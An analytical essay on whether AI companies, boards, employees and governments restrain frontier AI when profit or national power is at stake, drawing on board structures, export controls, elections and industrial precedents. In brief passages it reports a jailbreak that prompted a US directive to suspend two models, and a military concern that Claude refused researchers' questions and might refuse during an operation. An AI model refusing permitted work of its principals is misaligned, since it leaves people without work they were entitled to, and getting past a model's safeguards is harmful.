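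The founders have a lot of money at stake. Dario Amodei kept about 237 million shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 each, they are worth about $19.7 billion. If a long delay cut the share price by 10%, he would lose about $2 billion on paper. But the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so only about $400 million of that loss would come from money he plans to keep. The pledge makes greed a weaker motive than the $2 billion loss suggests, though it doesn't reduce a founder's desire to win.

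A draft of Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, warned investors that the company's structure might lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even in the long run, and lower its share price. The company also said that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that the company hid the risk. They allow Anthropic to hold back but don't require it to.

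Other passages suggest the opposite. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. On thezvi's reading, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research, and that the only step it would take alone to pace development was to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic disclosed a delayed training run in the same document, so it doesn't rule out ever delaying on its own, but an investor could fairly conclude that a long delay is unlikely.

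Investors didn't seem worried, and paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic first proposed. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers in the months before the listing. The Irish Times reports that they asked few questions about its governance, although Underwood believes Anthropic will choose safety over money. Investors may expect the governance structure to cost them little, or expect growth to make up for the cost.

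Shareholders without control still have influence, because Anthropic needs more money. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion at the end of September, and the listing and a private share sale brought in at most another $107.3 billion. More than $650 billion must still come from customers, lenders or new investors. The founders can ignore a shareholder vote, but if a long delay reduced revenue, they would have to persuade people to keep funding the company.

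### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit company that the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him.

Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, venture capitalists, and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman resigned.

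The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft had no vote. But if the directors had held out, they might have been left controlling a company with hardly any staff. The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product, because the directors accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them and named no model they wanted to withhold. They also explained themselves so poorly that employees had little reason to take their side. A board that published evidence of a specific danger might have won more support.

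In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed a revised restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can remove them. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%.

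OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general, the committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. These powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trustees, who can influence a release only through the directors they choose.

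The committee has weaknesses too. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the restructuring took effect, so they would often be overruling themselves. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has some distance from the corporation's board because he attends its meetings only as an observer. The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success, whereas Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in Anthropic. A delay that took 10% off OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation, money it could otherwise spend on charity.

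### What staff can do

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, asked the US government for an international framework to slow AI development. Axios reports that its signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that co-founders and chief scientists also supported it. The signatories did not ask their employers to stop work, and they cited the "intense competitive pressure" on each company.

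Their reasons varied. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he called his numbers very approximate. He wanted time for outside audits, better control mechanisms and research into how models work internally. The policy writer Dean Ball, who also signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than today. Both statements appear in thezvi's collection of reactions, *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

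The letter is good evidence of what the signatories believe, but it is little evidence of their power over employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked more of staff. He argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to work on making frontier models more capable, because the danger was already so great and each person or company that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. If he is right, employees have reason to stop this work without waiting for the US government to act.

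The revolt at OpenAI in 2023 shows that staff can defeat a board in less than a week when nearly all of them act together. They brought back a chief executive, which also protected the value of their shares. A strike for slower development would put that value at risk. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. Even a small group of specialists could therefore cost the company a lot of money if they were willing to leave.

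Owning shares gives employees a financial reason not to push for restraint. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell back up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In the listing, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most of the rest is locked up for up to 180 days. Someone with $10 million of stock could sell $1 million immediately. If the share price then fell by a fifth because the company withheld its next model, the remaining $9 million would lose $1.8 million in value on paper.

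The effect may partly reverse once the lock-up ends. An employee who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to refuse work or resign, while a colleague with a mortgage and unsold stock may not feel able to.

People who resign give up their influence inside the company. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within weeks he had joined Anthropic. By leaving, he warned the public and strengthened a company he trusted more, but OpenAI lost an internal critic. Resignations over safety can also add a competitor to the AI race. Anthropic's seven founders had left OpenAI earlier, and their company became one of its strongest competitors.

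Employees who stay can report what they see, and the law protects some of them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Anthropic's listing also brings its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. It could protect an engineer who reported that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safeguards.

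Neither law covers every worried employee. California's protection from retaliation applies mainly to people whose job is to manage the risks, so a salesperson or an engineer on another team may fall outside it. A company can also take a large risk without lying to shareholders. And employees with legal protection can still fear losing money or their careers. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with losing equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

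### Has a board ever blocked a profitable decision?

There is no public record of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee overruling managers to stop a profitable model. The companies describe the delays of 2026 as management decisions. OpenAI's committee may have influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell how.

The closest case to a company being made to give up profit is OpenAI dropping a plan, which investors wanted, to end its nonprofit's control. That plan concerned ownership, and the pressure to drop it came largely from two state officials with legal authority over charities. OpenAI's board had supported it. A public purpose seems to bind a company more firmly when someone outside the company can go to court to enforce it. Only shareholders can go to court to enforce the duty to balance profit against purpose.

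Defenders of these structures can reply that a good board seldom needs to overrule anyone, because managers don't propose what they expect directors to reject, and a company with a public mission attracts leaders and staff who share it. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months without any known boardroom fight. That is consistent with the defenders' argument, but also with the founders making the decision themselves and the structure playing no part. Google, which has an ordinary corporate structure, also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon.

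The reply also depends on managers believing that the board could win a fight. Since November 2023, OpenAI's directors have known that staff and investors may defeat them, and Anthropic's trust can count on only three of seven votes. Both structures help leaders who already want to hold back resist a buyer or angry shareholders, but they do much less to restrain leaders who want to race.

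## Do governments restrain AI when it brings them money and power?

Governments can restrain AI in ways that boards and employees can't. They can ban a model, fine its developer, or impose the same delay on every company in the country. But a government that slows AI down gives up some of the tax revenue and military strength it expects from the technology.

AI could also give a government more power over its own citizens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse, and that AI could piece together the private details of every citizen's life from widely available data. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That protection matters when the regulator has its own uses for the technology.

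### Why a lone pause looks like a loss

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the rivalry between two countries with a short formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The weight ψ (psi) measures how much a rival's AI capability reduces a country's security. Suppose two countries each have a capability of 100 and ψ is 0.8, so each has a security of 100 − 80 = 20. If one pauses while the other advances to 110, the paused country's security falls to 100 − 88 = 12, although its own capability is still 100.

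| Security of a country that | if its rival pauses | if its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| pauses | 20 | 12 |
| advances | 30 | 22 |

Advancing adds 10 to a country's payoff whatever its rival does. Catalini and colleagues call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but with these numbers it is one only if the danger of AI is included. Without that danger, two countries that both advance get 22 each, more than the 20 each would get from a joint pause. Suppose each country that advances creates a risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by 3. Two countries that both advance then get 16 each, so they would prefer a joint pause, but a country that pauses alone gets only 9. The dilemma exists in this example whenever that loss is between 1 and 10. Above 10, a country does better to pause even if its rival keeps going.

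A government's choice therefore depends heavily on how much danger it sees for its own country. Catalini and colleagues expect fear of a rival to outweigh fear of misaligned AI, because defeat looks immediate while the danger from misalignment lies in the future. But a fiercer rivalry also makes a joint pause more attractive, since each country's progress cancels more of the other's. If it cancelled all of it (ψ = 1), two countries that advanced equally would gain no security.

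The formula is only a sketch, and the argument built on it assumes, like the racing models, that safety slows AI down. Armies have their own reasons to want AI that reliably follows orders, so some safety work would continue even in a fierce rivalry.

### State laws and the campaign to override them

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security. Those are serious arguments, but he also pointed out in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

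A year later Newsom signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York and Illinois also passed transparency laws. Amodei says Anthropic supported all three, and that such measures had "felt like all that was possible" but were not enough.

These laws are evidence that governments sometimes restrain a profitable industry. State governments may find this easier than national ones because they don't have to equip an army or worry about a foreign rival. In the formula, ψ is close to zero for a governor, though restraint could still cause the state to lose jobs and tax revenue. This would help explain why California could pass a law while the federal government was trying to stop states from doing so.

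In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. After another attempt in Congress failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Lathrop GPM (2026), a law firm, treats that order and Trump's later order on frontier models as parts of one policy of not letting heavy regulation stifle innovation.

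Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia then campaigned against money from AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) and won a seat in the state Senate.

Companies reasonably complain that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small developers. A single strong federal law would solve that problem. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that the administration has opposed binding AI safety requirements, so overriding state laws would have removed restraints without replacing them.

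### Washington after Mythos

The administration changed its position in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model could find flaws in critical systems, including those of banks, hospitals and the government. ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) calls the government's response an about-face from its earlier hands-off approach.

The response nearly stalled in late May, when the White House abruptly postponed the order after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. One of the main changes cut the time officials would have to examine a model from up to 90 days in the May draft to up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.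 Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are powerful enough for the order to cover. Officials base the decision on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licence or approval for new models.

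This arrangement gives the government early access to models that can find flaws in software, which helps it defend its own systems and could help its spies attack others. The order's tests don't cover biological weapons or loss of control over AI, where early access would be less obviously useful to an intelligence agency. A government that cared only about national power would have reason to set up much the same programme.

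The administration finished the detailed plan in August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it exempts open-weight models. TAG24's *Trump administration to review "closed" AI models before release* suggests that the exemption is meant to keep the United States competitive with China, whose developers release many open models. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because developers can't recall these models, but it makes more sense if the aim is to avoid falling behind China.

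Shortly before the August meeting, Trump told reporters that he didn't want to restrict AI companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China". In late September, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later, he signed the voluntary White House Accord.

The public can't judge how strict the vetting is because the administration had still not published the plan in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies*, a CNN report, says that major developers worked closely with the White House on both the order and the framework. Consulting them was sensible because they know far more about their models than officials do, but it also let them help write the rules for their own inspection.

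### The government takes a model offline

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control directive on 12 June to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

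The models were offline for more than two weeks before customers gradually got them back. The episode shows that the US government can act very quickly against a profitable product when it sees a national security threat. This counts against the view that competition with China always prevents restraint.

It is less clear whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. It replied that the method revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on its account because the government never published its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes.

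The directive also targeted foreigners' access. It didn't forbid Anthropic from developing the models or selling them to Americans, and the wider shutdown resulted from how Anthropic had to comply. Slowing American development would be a much harder choice for the government than keeping a powerful technology from foreigners, which preserves a national advantage.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. TAG24 quotes a similar criticism from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. He said the country still lacked a predictable legal process for evaluating frontier models, and that a voluntary system covering only closed models left a few companies with most of the uncertainty. An unpredictable power to block models can still make developers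 more careful, but it also encourages them to please officials, which doesn't necessarily make models safe.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department has pressed Anthropic to loosen restrictions on its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

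On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. His department could then stop its contractors from using Claude in military work. 10News reports that the government had never used this designation against an American company.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first, which was made under a law concerning the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

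On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation covers risks from "any person", so the majority decided the government didn't have to show hostile intent. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

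The Department of War's evidence shows that a military can see an AI company's restraint as a danger. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court considered that fear reasonable.

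Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling. In mid-November Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that, unless Anthropic wins, contractors that rely on its models face legal risk and disruption. But according to Mondaq, contractors must remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful technology. But it could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Instead, it restricted what other contractors could use, which made Anthropic's refusal much more expensive. The contract itself was worth little more than an average day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company's sales kept growing after the designation. A smaller developer that depended on military customers might have given in.

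While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the White House was working with it on the June order and the company's latest releases. Different parts of a government have different goals, so an official who favours restraint may have allies in one department and opponents in another.

### Selling chips to China

AI developers need advanced chips, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best ones. Selling them to China brings in revenue but helps a rival build stronger models. In the example with ψ at 0.8, a sale that raised China's capability by 5 would lower American security by 4, and a government would have to decide whether the revenue was worth that loss.

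The Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell one of these, the H20, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the administration allowed sales again, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue.

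At that rate, $10 billion of sales would bring the government $2.5 billion. The money gives officials a direct reason to approve exports, although it's small compared with the federal budget and probably didn't decide the matter alone. Supporters also make the strategic argument that Chinese developers may stay dependent on American chips if they can buy them, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Beijing seems to have taken this argument seriously, because in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

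Critics answer that China is short of computing power now, while the benefits of dependence are distant and uncertain. Their argument seems stronger if AI progress over the next few years matters most. Anthropic has long supported chip controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Export controls show that a government will give up billions of dollars in sales for security. But they are weak evidence that it would slow its own developers, because the controls hold back a rival. The decision to loosen them shows that commercial interests can win even when the main objection is that the rival would gain power.

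### Delay in Brussels and London, selective control in Beijing

Before the European Union passed the AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, in 2024, its members disagreed about how far to restrain their own companies. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final law still included binding duties for such models.

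A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Some of these duties will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. In 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay.

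The European Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The delay left in place the separate duties for developers of the most capable models, which began in August 2025. So it is better evidence that European governments worry about the cost of regulation than that they have given up on restraining frontier AI.

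Britain has delayed for longer. The Labour government that came to power in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that the government had not yet delivered them, and describes it as wanting AI to bring economic growth and better public services while reducing AI's risks. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill to introduce the rules.

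Britain also lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's large market and China's economic weight, as Ritchie and colleagues point out. A strict British law might lead companies to invest elsewhere without changing what they build. British governments have found it easier to study the danger. They hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and created an institute to test advanced models, but neither required any developer to stop.

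China regulates some uses of AI heavily and promotes others. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on political content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. But the 2023 rules exempt research and development that doesn't provide a service to the public. Under its "AI Plus" plan, the government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027.

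The Chinese government restrains AI where it might threaten public order or the Communist Party's control, and promotes it where it expects AI to strengthen the economy. Washington's approach is similar. Both governments have shown that they can control how companies release AI, but neither has used that power to limit how capable its own country's models become.

### What the industry bought

AI companies and their investors became major political donors after the fight over SB 1047. The largest industry group, a super PAC called Leading the Future, wants a single national framework for AI. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that the group planned to spend $125 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave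 $12.5 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor.

The group told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left, but filings with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million left. The larger figures include nonprofit groups that don't file the same reports, which may explain much of the difference.

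Groups that favoured stricter safety rules also spent heavily. By late June, they had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million from the "pro-innovation" side, according to Transformer figures published in Fortune (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million to one of the safety groups, Public First Action. The industry side had more in reserve, with about $31 million in Leading the Future's accounts in July. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups as far behind in fundraising.

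AI companies' election spending seems to have bought them little. Leading the Future won three Republican primaries in March, in districts where the party's nominee was almost certain to win in November. By June, Fortune had looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in November the group lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered.

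Election results can understate the influence of money, though. A legislator who fears a well-funded opponent may drop a bill before anyone votes on it, and a candidate who wins easily may still feel grateful to a donor. The industry also got an order with 30 days of access instead of 90 without winning any elections.

### What the voters changed

In an October 2026 survey cited by National Law Review, 66% of registered American voters wanted more regulation of AI. But people dislike AI for many reasons, including its effects on jobs and energy bills (WYSU, 2026). A voter who worries about the price of electricity may want fewer data centres without having a view on whether Anthropic should delay a training run.

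On 3 November voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. But 21 of them were in Ohio, and the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Even so, local opposition could slow AI by accident. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Hashim, warns that short-term bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Companies could build elsewhere, so the effect on AI development would probably be smaller.

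Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats also won both houses of Congress. From January 2027 they will control committees and be able to demand documents and testimony. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Congress is much less likely to override state laws.

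Passing a strong federal law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member voted.

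Hashim nevertheless expects a law with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models to pass early in 2027. He thinks Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, AI companies will soften their opposition, and Trump might sign the law. National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility. The evidence so far favors that more cautious view, because Trump had rejected "brakes" only weeks before the election and Hashim himself says AI didn't decide the election. A serious accident could change that quickly, as Mythos changed the administration's position on vetting.

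National Law Review says the measures most likely to pass are those both parties already support, such as protecting children online and controlling chip exports. Neither would require an American developer to delay a frontier model.

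## Have companies and states given up profitable or powerful technologies before?

AI companies and governments have so far held back AI only for short periods, and often only after an accident or a security scare. With older technologies, chemical companies, nuclear plant owners, geneticists and the nuclear powers have all accepted limits on profitable or powerful work. Some of those limits lasted for decades, but one government secretly broke a limit it had helped create, and did so from the start.

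### The chemical industry promises to do better

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, and required all its members to join. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress.

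In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business that year.

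Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The slower improvement is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox gave each company its own baseline. That test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. It is safer to conclude only that the programme did not make its members improve faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but Lenox, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), credited public pressure and more efficient production.

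King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. The association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules, and a careless company could use its membership as a "smoke screen" to look like a careful one. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which used data up to 2001 and corrected for the kind of company that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out about three and a half years of cuts.

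The same two researchers found that the programme worked much better against accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The programme probably worked better against accidents because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Members paid for new safety procedures that also protected themselves, but their neighbours still bore much of the harm from pollution.

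King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes need an outside threat and impartial checks. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. But in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that it had no significant average effect on accidents. Auditors may change little if they check a company's procedures against a standard that sets no limit on the harm, a weakness the White House Accord of 2026 shares.

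### Nuclear plant owners inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports 100 cancelled plants and no new licence for 32 years afterwards. Slower growth in electricity demand and rising building costs also contributed, but the owners of every other plant saw how much one company's mistake could cost them. Before the end of the year they founded INPO to inspect one another's plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute, calls its success surprising.

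The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power over its members. It evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards stricter than the law required, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. INPO relied on peer pressure to get problems fixed. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly closed meeting at which chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. INPO also sends its reports to an insurer that the utilities own. After an accident, that insurer would have to pay for damaged property and replacement electricity.

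The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reinforces the peer pressure. It does its own inspections and can fine a utility or close its plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice took its concerns about a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry had no equivalent. The utilities also competed less than chemical companies did, because of government regulation, and many could pass the cost of safety on to their customers.

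INPO keeps its reports secret, arguing that plant staff would be less open if the public could read them. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The utilities knew about the problem in those cases, but the public might not have.

No American plant has since had an accident as serious as the one in 1979. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. Both organizations also missed a deep hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers there discovered in 2002.

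As with nuclear utilities, a serious failure at one AI company could harm the others, as Anthropic has warned its investors. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) helped owners keep existing plants running, and plants with fewer breakdowns sell more electricity. It never asked a utility to build a weaker reactor or leave one switched off purely as a precaution. INPO is therefore a good precedent for embedded evaluators and shared incident reports, but a poor one for delaying a frontier model.

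### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company's position on CFCs changed.

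In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also urged the government to wait two or three years for better evidence, and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. But one of its customers, the large household products maker Johnson Wax, gave up CFC sprays that year. Other companies followed, and federal agencies moved to ban most of the remaining CFC sprays. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market. AI developers fear a similar loss if they slow down alone.

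By the early 1980s, new studies had lowered the estimate of eventual ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while the old chemicals were legal. DuPont's 1975 promise was still in force, but it gave the company no reason to develop substitutes that would make stopping easier.

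In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont (1986) wrote that it could introduce alternatives to CFCs in volume within about five years if it had the necessary incentives. That September it publicly supported international limits.

DuPont stood to profit from those limits. Its CFC business had thin margins, but it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At those prices, it could match its CFC revenue by selling a tenth to a fifth of the volume. Few competitors had the skill to make the substitutes. Customers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of their products' cost. If the gas in a $500 refrigerator cost $5, a fivefold increase would add $20, or 4%. But no customer would pay even that voluntarily, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

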